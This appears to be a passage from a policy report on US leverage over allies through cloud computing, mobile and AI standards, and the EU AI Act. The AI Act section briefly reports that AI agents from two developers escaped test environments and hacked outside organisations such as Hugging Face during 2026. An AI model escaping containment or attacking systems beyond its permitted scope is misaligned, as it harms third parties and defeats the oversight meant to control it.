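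An eighteen-day cut-off is too short to drive most customers away, and the public version came back. But allies can no longer assume that only American adversaries will be cut off. Segal warns that Washington will erode foreign trust in American technology if it politicises its relationship with the laboratories. An ally that wants to be sure of keeping a model needs a copy on its own servers. Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters, so for now that means using an open-weight model, and Chinese companies make most of the best ones.

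## American cloud companies in Europe and the Gulf

A government that downloads an open-weight model still needs a data centre to run it in, and many governments rent theirs from American companies. Muhanna's scenario has no indicator for cloud computing. American companies have a very large lead in market share, the obvious candidate, but that lead does not show whether Washington could use the companies against their customers or whether the customers could leave.

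### Revenue, ownership and location

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 per cent of world cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 per cent two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 their share was back at 61 per cent, in a market that had grown by 55 per cent to $168 billion a quarter. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon at 26 per cent, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16.

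Newer American companies made up for the fall. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, had 3 per cent of the market and Anthropic had 2. The American companies on Haranas's list had about 79 per cent in total and the Chinese companies about 10, counting each company listed at "around 1 percent" as 1 per cent. SAP, with about 1 per cent, is the only company from the European Union on the list.

European cloud companies do only slightly better at home than abroad. In 2024 they had 15 per cent of the European market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their sales more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29 per cent to 15 per cent by 2022 and then stayed there.

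AI computing power is a better guide to who can train and run large models. The first row below comes from Haranas's list and the others from Epoch AI. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US takes over 70 per cent of world AI computing power and widens its gap with China") (何, 2026) reports the 2026 figure.

| What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue by company's home country, third quarter of 2026 | About 79% | About 10% |
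| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| AI computing power by destination, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing power by destination, first half of 2026 | 78% | Not given |
| Large AI clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The rows measure different things. If a German carmaker rents Microsoft's chips in Frankfurt, the sale counts as American revenue and the chips as American property, but the computing power is in Germany. Revenue also leaves out companies that mostly use their chips themselves. Meta sells little cloud computing, yet it is one of the five companies in the ownership row, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that the five companies' share had risen from 63 per cent in early 2024.

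China's share depends heavily on the unit of measurement. It has about 18 per cent of the world's chips by number, according to 何, but many of them are weak. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Chinese ownership at about 11 per cent measured by electricity use. That is twice the share measured by arithmetic speed, because less efficient chips need more power for the same work. The European Union has under 5 per cent, according to MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based partly on Epoch's data.

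Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that neither ownership nor location amounts to government control. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record each country's positions both through its companies and on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam, by contrast, has one position through its companies and four on its territory.

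A host government may not know who is buying AI chips in its country. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials could not enforce American export rules because they lacked proper records of the buyers. The government had asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

### How Washington can reach a foreign customer

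American investigators can get a foreign customer's data by serving a legal order on the cloud provider. Microsoft once refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not extend to Ireland. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers headquartered in the United States to produce any data in their "possession, custody or control", even if they store it abroad (Capri, 2026, *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*). For an AI service, this data can include users' prompts, the model's answers, and records of who used the service, when and from where.

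Keeping the servers in Europe therefore does not protect a customer against such an order. Encryption does protect the customer if no one else has the key. But an AI model normally has to process a prompt in readable form, so encryption protects stored files better than data sent to AI services.

Once the president sanctions someone, American companies cannot legally serve that person, and those that do risk heavy fines or criminal charges. Companies often cannot tell exactly what the rules forbid, so a cautious one may withdraw more services than it has to.

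The effect is slower if the customer runs American software on its own machines, because the software keeps working but no longer gets updates. Attackers can study each published security fix to find the flaw it repairs, then look for machines that still have the flaw. A ministry could probably run unpatched software for weeks, but doing so for years would be reckless. Suppliers can also cut off only part of their business. In March 2022, Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia (Microsoft, 2023), a milder step than switching off existing customers.

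American cloud companies can also restrict services without an order from Washington. Israel is a close American ally, but in September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of that country's defence ministry after a *Guardian* article prompted an internal review (Smith, 2025). Even a customer that trusts the US government completely therefore depends on the company's judgement.

### The prosecutor's email

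The clearest European case concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. European politicians took this as proof that Washington could disable an institution on their soil.

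Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the ICC since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft thus confirmed that Khan was disconnected but did not say who disconnected him. It later told a committee of British MPs that the decision was the court's. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, it then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for the record to be corrected. It still maintains that the ICC decides which of its own users have access.

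If Microsoft is right, the episode is stronger evidence of American power than the original report suggested. The court would have removed its own prosecutor from the system to keep Microsoft from breaching the sanctions. Washington would then have obtained the result without ordering Microsoft to do anything, and Microsoft could truthfully say that it had kept serving the court.

The sanctions have not stopped the court's work. By December 2025 they covered eleven people but not the court itself, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Reuters had reported in September that Washington was considering sanctions on the whole court. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that such sanctions would "bring things to a halt", because American companies would then have to stop serving the court.

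The court has found some services easier to replace than others. Khan had a new email provider within months, and in October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company, though it was still using Microsoft in early 2026. The prosecutor's evidence is harder to move because it is held in specialised American systems, including one from the Chicago company Relativity under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million.

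### What "sovereign cloud" protects against

American companies have tried to keep worried European customers by offering "sovereign" clouds. According to Fortune, Microsoft promised in 2025 to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations. The promise is serious, but a company normally has to obey an order until a judge suspends it. Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 but still switched off its models the same evening.

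Other offers change who runs the service. Amazon opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. In France, two French-controlled companies run American software. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software, and Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's. These arrangements differ in how an American order could affect them.

| Arrangement | American order for data | American order to stop service |
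|---|---|---|
| American cloud with European data centres | Reaches the data | Can take effect at once |
| Separate European subsidiary of an American company | Probably reaches the data, since the parent controls the subsidiary | Local staff might keep it running for a time, without updates |
| European company running American software | Much harder to enforce, since no American company holds the data | Service continues, but updates stop |
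| European company running open-source software | Much harder to enforce | Little immediate effect, though new chips could become unavailable |

The table gives judgements about how the law would probably work, most of which no government has tested. A European company with large American operations would be more exposed than the table suggests. Even so, the table shows why buyers can learn very little from a "sovereign" label on a product.

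The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to reduce reliance on foreign cloud services. The draft contains criteria for judging whether a service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). Member states would assess the risks, and public bodies would buy under a common framework, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

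The proposal has four levels of sovereignty. A key clause could let providers from outside the EU qualify for the third, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026). If the clause is generous, American cloud companies would be able to keep most public contracts, and Großwald expects them to lobby over the definitions. Szczepanski notes in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (2026) that the proposal never defines sovereignty and that large American companies were already criticising it on the day it came out. Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before the proposal becomes law.

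The draft also sets a target of tripling Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which works out at 17 to 25 per cent growth a year. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because each new generation of chips does more work in the same building. But the target is too modest to suggest that Europe would catch up, and Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share of AI computing power will be about 5 per cent in 2031.

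### Is Europe spending the money?

Europe is starting to pay for alternatives. The market research company Gartner (2026) forecast in February that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026 and $23.1 billion in 2027, when it would overtake North America's. Because the forecast also counts North American spending, "sovereign" here does not mean "non-American".

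These sums would not transform the market quickly. European customers spent about $70 billion on cloud services in 2024. If that market has doubled in two years, as the world market has, it is now worth about $140 billion. Even if European companies won all the growth in sovereign spending in 2026, their share of the market would rise only from 15 per cent to about 19. Gartner also expects 80 per cent of the sovereign spending to come from new projects and from older systems not yet in any cloud, so most of it would take no existing work from American providers.

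Some decisions have begun to follow the speeches. One is the court's move to OpenDesk. Another is by the German armed forces, which, Großwald reported in April 2026, would not use the American company Palantir for a military cloud and AI project and were examining European suppliers. Neither decision is large for the cloud market, but both meet the test for hedging because they involve real contracts and a less familiar supplier.

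The timing fits Farrell and Newman better than structural realism. If states reacted to concentrated power itself, Europe would have acted between 2017 and 2022, when European companies' share of their own market fell by half. There were speeches and some projects, but customers kept buying from American companies. Herman von Hebel, who became the ICC's chief administrator in 2013, told Justice Info that nobody then discussed the nationality of the court's suppliers, and that digital sovereignty reached the top of everyone's agenda only after Trump returned to power.

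### Data centres in the Gulf

European governments worry about losing the American services they have, while the Gulf states have been trying to obtain more. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts of its part of the campus to open in 2026. Saudi Arabia also founded an AI company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund in May 2025.

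The Emirates and Saudi Arabia need American permission to buy the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. CSIS notes that the approvals came with security and reporting conditions. The agreement with the Emirates also ties the campus in Abu Dhabi to monitoring and investment commitments. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, so each expansion in Abu Dhabi should also add to American capacity.

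The Gulf states have announced much more computing capacity than they have installed. A popular ranking by Voronoi (2025), a data graphics website, puts the Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. That figure cannot be working capacity and evidently includes unbuilt projects. It exceeds Stanford HAI's total for the whole world, which is 17.1 million. The ranking also lists only 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each would have to be more than 120 times as powerful as an H100.

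The 70,000 chips approved for purchase are a more realistic measure of scale. If each does about two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100, together they would provide the equivalent of 175,000 H100s, or about 1 per cent of Stanford HAI's total. In 2026, CSIS still described the Emirati cluster as planned. Epoch AI warned in April that the war in Iran could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI if the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz dragged on.

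The Gulf data centers will be on Emirati and Saudi land, often with local owners, which gives the host countries some leverage, but Washington can block further chip shipments. That threat is strong while the data centers are expanding and weakens once they are full. Installed chips would keep working for years, although the operators would fall behind competitors with newer ones.

The Gulf states seem to accept this. Gartner expects the whole of the Middle East and North Africa to spend $250 million on sovereign cloud infrastructure in 2026, 2 per cent of the European figure. The Gulf states have some bargaining power because they are wealthy, have cheap energy and can mention Huawei as another supplier in negotiations.

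### American and Chinese packages

After years in which the United States relied mainly on export controls, the Trump administration set up the American AI Exports Program to promote the sale of complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software to allies and partners. CSIS reports that two government lenders can help pay for these packages. The Export-Import Bank offers loans, guarantees and insurance for American technology, and the International Development Finance Corporation says AI data centres have become the most common request from partner governments.

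Huawei has been selling such packages in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East. It can combine a data centre with chips, cooling, networking, software, training and maintenance. It often built the country's phone network too, so it already knows the engineers and the ministry officials. CSIS argues that a package with a weaker chip can still win if the price is low enough. A government putting its land registry online, for example, does not need the most advanced accelerator.

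Huawei is less competitive for large AI projects because it has few chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A foreign government that ordered a very large Huawei system would compete with Chinese laboratories for chips.

A ministry that buys from Huawei has similar worries to one that buys from an American supplier, because it depends on China instead of the United States for repairs and updates. Buying from both costs more and requires engineers who understand both systems, but it makes a threat from either government less serious. If many developing countries do this, the American programme could lead to large equipment sales without giving Washington much control.

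### Full independence and partial substitutes

Almost no state could build the whole system alone. Liu and Turobov's 137 elements include materials, chip design and packaging as well as data centres. A European cloud would still run on Nvidia chips, which Washington can restrict. Capri argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure under the models, including undersea cables. American technology companies account for 70 per cent of usable cables.

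Leaving a provider is also expensive because customers adapt their data, procedures, security and staff training to its products, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that countries usually gain more from adopting a technology quickly than from inventing it, so the United Kingdom should not try to replicate expensive infrastructure and models. Milward had a commercial interest in this argument, but Jeffrey Ding's historical work supports his point about adoption.

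Milward was less convincing when an MP asked how safe it was for the government to depend on Microsoft. "The infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels," he replied, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). His reply covered where the infrastructure is, although the MP had asked about control. He also said that only 1,800 of roughly 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud were available from models based in Britain. British customers reach the rest through data centres abroad.

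The better reply to Capri and Milward is that a state can weaken a threat without becoming independent. Suppose a cut-off would cost a government €10 million a day and the service would take 200 days to replace, for a total of €2 billion. If the government kept a standby system that could take over four-fifths of the work after a week, the first week would cost €70 million and the remaining 193 days €2 million each, for a total of €456 million. The standby system would reduce the damage by more than three-quarters, even though it is worse than the American one and covers only part of the work.

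Standby systems suit email, payments and public records, which run on ordinary servers. They help less with AI, because a government would need to keep scarce accelerators idle or find a local company willing to give up its own. They also don't prevent surveillance, since the data stays with the American provider until the emergency. To protect sensitive data from the CLOUD Act, a government would have to move it in advance.

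### An indicator for cloud

The United States would still control cloud computing if companies headquartered there received at least 60 per cent of cloud spending outside China, and if most large allied governments could not move half of their essential systems within 90 days to services that an American order could not stop. Both thresholds are judgements. Ninety days is roughly how long a government might manage with unpatched software and improvised procedures.

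The United States easily meets the market-share condition in December 2026. If Chinese companies made all their sales at home and American companies made none in China, the American share of the market outside China would be about 88 per cent.

The other condition is probably met too, but the evidence is indirect because governments do not publish how many of their essential systems they could move. European companies had only 15 per cent of their home market at the last count, and the ICC was still moving away from Microsoft a year after the sanctions, although it is a small organisation with an unusually strong reason to leave. The risk assessments in the EU's proposed law could eventually show how many essential systems can be moved. A government could find out sooner by switching off its American services for a weekend and recording which systems stopped working.

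## Mobile networks, AI standards and the EU AI Act

Many Europeans reach American cloud services over mobile networks that China's Huawei built to shared international specifications. Muhanna's remaining indicator is a single transatlantic regulatory regime, and in the unipolar scenario the United States also prevails in the bodies that write technical standards. Neither condition holds in December 2026. American companies draft mobile standards with Chinese, European and Korean companies, and the European Commission may soon investigate two American AI developers under a law that has no American counterpart.

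### How engineers write a mobile standard

3GPP, the industry body for mobile networks, is a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, including ETSI in Europe and ATIS in North America. According to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026), its specifications have no legal standing until those organisations publish them as standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, approves the radio specifications as a worldwide standard. But 3GPP sends its specifications for the core network, the computers that route calls and data, straight to its regional partners. Governments therefore have a formal say over the radio specifications and much less over the rest.

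Engineers from equipment makers, chip designers and phone companies start the drafting by submitting written proposals to a working group, which tries to reach consensus on them. If it cannot, 3GPP's working procedures allow the chair to call a vote, in which each member has one vote and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. Members who together cast more than 29 per cent of the votes can therefore block a proposal. Because a large company can register several subsidiaries as members, 3GPP introduced a limit in 2023 of 16 votes per corporate group in each ballot.

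The think tank ITIF (2021) discussed accusations that Chinese delegates vote as a bloc for whatever their government prefers. Bloc voting could decide an election but would rarely decide a technical question directly. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists more than 100 elections between March 2021 and May 2025 but only 17 technical votes. A company gets what it wants mostly by writing proposals that its competitors' engineers will accept.

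No country dominates the elected posts either. The table counts officials by their employer's home country or region, using a list that 3GPP published in late 2025.

| Employer's home | Chairs | Vice-chairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Europe | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| United States | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| South Korea | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Motorola Mobility (American, owned by China's Lenovo) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

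Chinese companies hold about a third of the posts and American companies a fifth. But the rules require chairs to be impartial, and they discourage groups from choosing a chair and vice-chairs from the same region, so the spread of posts is partly deliberate. Officials also change employers. Wanshi Chen worked for Qualcomm, an American chip designer, when 3GPP's members elected him to lead its radio work in 2021 (Kagan, *Dr. Wanshi Chen of Qualcomm new chair of 3GPP RAN Plenary*). By April 2026 he was at Apple (slides for ATIS's *3GPP Release 20*, 2026).

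### How a standard becomes income

A patented method of correcting errors in a radio signal, for example, competes with alternatives until 3GPP adopts it in a standard. Every manufacturer that implements that part of the standard then needs a licence to the patent, which is called a standard-essential patent. To stop patent owners from exploiting this position, standards bodies ask them to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

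One way to work out a fair royalty is to estimate what everyone should pay in total for the whole standard, then divide that among the owners by their share of the patents. LexisNexis' *5G Report 2026* (2026) uses a conservative figure of $15.1 billion a year for all mobile patents, so a 1% share is worth about $151 million a year. The report ranks patent owners by three measures: the number of 5G patent families (groups of patents on the same invention), an index of their value based on citations and international coverage, and the number of technical proposals to 3GPP.

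| Company | Home | Rank by number | Rank by value | Rank by proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qualcomm | United States | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Samsung | South Korea | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| LG Electronics | South Korea | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Huawei leads on two of the three measures, but an American company, Qualcomm, still leads if command of a standard is judged by licensing income. Qualcomm's licensing business brought in about $5.6 billion in its 2024 financial year and Huawei's about $630 million in 2024, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race*. Nokia and Ericsson also earned more than Huawei. Huawei has paid nearly three times as much in royalties over the years as it has received. It makes phones and network equipment as well as licensing patents, and has capped its 5G patent royalty at $2.50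 a device, according to ABI Research's *What's Huawei's New Patent Strategy?*.

The patent counts are weak evidence. Companies declare their own patents essential, and ETSI, which records the declarations, does not check them. LexisNexis found errors of about 18 per cent in the raw data. Different rankings have put Huawei, Ericsson or Nokia first, and a 2022 study by the US patent office found no clear leader among six companies. The ranking also depends on which version of the standard is counted. Huawei and Qualcomm have the most patents on the first version of 5G, but LG leads on the first version of its successor, 5G-Advanced, with no American company in the top seven.

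A patent essential to a mobile standard gives its owner less leverage than lithography machines give ASML. The owner has promised to license it, and can normally ask a court to stop sales only if a manufacturer won't pay a fair price. Courts in Britain and China now set worldwide royalty rates, so a court in London or Chongqing may decide how much an American company earns in royalties. The specifications are also public, so nobody can cut a country off from them, and a mobile standard is therefore hardly a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense.

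After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details with Huawei's engineers in standards meetings. Some held back, which left more of the drafting to Huawei. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let American companies take part in these discussions.

### What happened when Washington asked allies to exclude Huawei

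The United States has had more success keeping Huawei's equipment out of networks than reducing the company's role in setting standards. It feared that China could order Huawei to spy through its equipment or disable the equipment. The United States and Japan began excluding Huawei from public contracts in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *EU nations divided over regulation of high-risk 5G telecom suppliers*. The Verge's *EU supports Huawei use in 5G networks in defiance of US* reported that the European Union declined to ban Huawei in January 2020, despite American pressure. The EU recommended restrictions on "high-risk" suppliers and left the decisions to its member states.

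Progress was slow. Three years later, 10 of the 27 members had restricted such suppliers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *StrandConsult Analysis*. Kroet (2024) reported 11 in August 2024, and daily.dev's summary of a May 2026 article gives 13. These totals include members that restrict Huawei in only part of the network or give operators many years to comply. In the table, the French deadline comes from Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2025), the judgement on the German agreement from the French research institute Ifri (2025), and the Austrian entry from Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026).

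| Country | Position on Huawei in 5G networks |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government ordered removal by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | Among the first EU members to impose a ban |
| France | Removal deadline moved to 2032 for less sensitive sites |
| Germany | Agreement in July 2024, "largely symbolic"; Huawei equipment at about 60% of 5G sites |
| Spain | Telefónica has a contract for a Huawei core network until 2030 |
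| Austria | Regulator has approved Chinese components in Magenta's network; two of the three main operators oppose a forced switch |

Britain's decision on Huawei shows how a lead in one technology can help in another. In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G, despite months of hard lobbying by Washington for a ban. In May the US Commerce Department restricted the chips that foreign foundries could make for Huawei. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to use replacement parts they could not vouch for, so in July the government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks.

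That method has been less effective elsewhere, partly because operators would have to pay for the change. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Magenta cited an industry estimate that replacing Chinese equipment could cost European operators up to €40 billion. Both Xinhua and the operators have reason to favour a high estimate, but the work is plainly large. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that favours removal, estimates that high-risk suppliers provide 35 to 100 per cent of the radio equipment in about 30 European networks.

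In January 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would make exclusion compulsory, giving operators 36 months to remove risky suppliers' equipment. Germany and Spain led the opposition because they feared Chinese retaliation and higher costs for AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*. By September, governments wanted a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). In late November, they had reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Huawei would still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the abandoned power could have applied to any country outside the EU. In principle,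 Brussels could therefore have used it against the United States.

Even if the United States persuaded every European country to exclude Huawei, American companies would not control Europe's networks. Rolf and Schindler (2025) observe in *State Platform Capitalism* that Huawei has no American rival in this equipment. The main alternatives are Ericsson and Nokia, so the United States can persuade some allies to refuse Huawei but has to rely on European companies to replace it.

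### The contest over 6G

3GPP plans to approve the work on its first 6G specifications in March 2027 and to freeze the final code in March 2029. It has already agreed to keep a signal format from 5G and to reuse most of 5G's error-correcting codes. That favours companies with strong 5G patents, including both Qualcomm and Huawei.

Companies are already competing to shape the 6G agenda. Influence at this stage comes more from early studies than from formal approval, according to ABI Research's *6G After MWC26 Barcelona Signals a Shift from Vision to Influence*. China Mobile, a state-owned operator, led the study of what 6G radio should be able to do, and 3GPP approved it in June, according to gmt8press' *China Mobile led the completion* (2026). But delegates could not agree that month on how operators should move from 5G to 6G. A great deal of money depends on that decision, because it will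 help determine how much equipment operators have to replace. The radio group's next plenary meeting starts in Boston on 7 December.

The Fierce Network opinion article *America has already lost the 6G race* bases its title on an estimate that China has filed about 35 per cent of early 6G patents. The filings are a sign of Chinese investment, but no patent can be essential to the 6G standard yet because 3GPP has not written it. A company can file thousands of applications on methods that 3GPP's working groups later reject.

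The American government has formed its own alliance on 6G security and leadership, led by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* describes it as a political forum that does not write specifications. The alliance may help American companies coordinate their proposals, but they still have to persuade Chinese and European engineers in 3GPP. In Muhanna's scheme, rival 6G coalitions would be an early sign of a bipolar world. For now the coalitions are political and there is only one engineering process, so mobile standards are unified, as they would be under digital unipolarity, but they are not American.

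### Standards for AI

AI has no equivalent of 3GPP. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members represent countries, and a draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not prove that a particular model is safe.

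The national labels are again misleading. The American standards institute provides the committee's secretariat, while its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei.

Governments have a more direct role at the ITU, where Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition and other uses of AI. Poorer countries without large standards bodies sometimes adopt ITU standards as national policy, so ITU approval of Chinese proposals could help Chinese exporters. But American and European opposition stopped a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed in 2019.

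The United States does much of its own work on AI standards through NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. NIST has also published a detailed comparison of the framework with ISO/IEC 42001, which makes it easier for a company to follow both and helps spread American ideas. But a foreign company can use the framework without giving Washington any power over the company.

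Beijing's 2024 guidelines called for more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and for Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. Participation is easy to count but may mean very little, since a delegate can take part in drafting a standard without changing it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. It could appeal to governments that have little influence over American companies, but to set standards in practice it would have to persuade developers to follow them.

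American companies have set standards without a committee. Programmers write for Nvidia's CUDA because most AI software already runs on it, and each new program gives others another reason to use it. Nvidia owns CUDA, decides how it changes and uses licence terms to discourage companies from running it on other makers' chips. This is much closer to American control than anything in 3GPP.

Other American conventions give their creators little power. Many Chinese developers let customers call their models with the same commands they use for OpenAI's, which makes switching easy. In 2024 Anthropic published a protocol for connecting AI models to other software, and its American competitors adopted it. Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation in December 2025. The widespread use of these formats shows that American companies were first, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can charge for them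 or withdraw them.

### What the EU can do to an American developer

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers companies that sell AI in Europe wherever they are based. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, summarise their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

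The first test may come soon. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said that the Commission was assessing the replies.

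The legal case is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers this. If the Commission drops the matter, it will therefore be hard to tell whether it gave in to Washington or expected to lose in court.

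On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The stated positions of the United States and the EU are further apart than they were before the AI Act.

### Do European rules still spread?

The law professor Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed it in a book, *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the EU can regulate the world without anyone else's agreement. Companies want to keep selling to its 450 million people, and European consumers cannot move abroad to escape strict rules. If a company finds it cheaper to make one product than two, it applies the European rules everywhere. It may then lobby its own government to impose them on competitors that sell only at home.

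This argument applies partly to AI models. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so an EU rule about training data or safety tests can affect the version that Americans use. But a developer can easily keep a finished product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed AI features on its phones there. If many companies did this, the rules would change only what Europeans can buy.

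Some evidence suggests that the EU's approach has had influence outside Europe. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. South Korea passed a law with stricter duties for high-impact uses of AI, an approach similar to the EU's. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Californian law resembles part of the European code, but this does not prove that the EU was the source, because legislators in both places were drawing on practices that AI developers had already adopted.

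American governments have long tried to limit this influence. Rolf and Schindler write that Washington has so far held the threat of foreign regulation "largely at bay". In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get lower steel tariffs if it changed its digital rules.

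The EU then weakened the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. According to The National Law Review, they will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

American pressure is only one possible explanation for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance. The choice of which rules to postpone suggests that Washington's wishes were not decisive. The postponed duties for high-risk systems affect many European companies. The rules on general-purpose models fall mainly on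 American ones, and the Commission got its powers to enforce those rules on schedule. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images.

### Agreement and coercion

The indicator measures whether the United States and Europe share one regime, which could happen in several ways. They might negotiate common rules or recognise each other's safety tests because both sides gain from doing so. Europe might also drop rules it wanted to keep because the United States threatened to impose tariffs or withhold chips.

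A negotiated regime would be weak evidence of digital unipolarity, because countries of equal power often agree on common standards, as the companies in 3GPP do. Convergence by coercion would be stronger evidence, provided that Europe adopted rules it would otherwise have rejected. It would show that the United States could use its lead in chips or models to get its way in another field, as it did with Huawei in Britain.

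A government that gives up its rules under threat may restore them once it needs the United States less, so coercion is weaker evidence that the American lead will last. The strongest evidence would be European governments still following American rules after the threat had gone.

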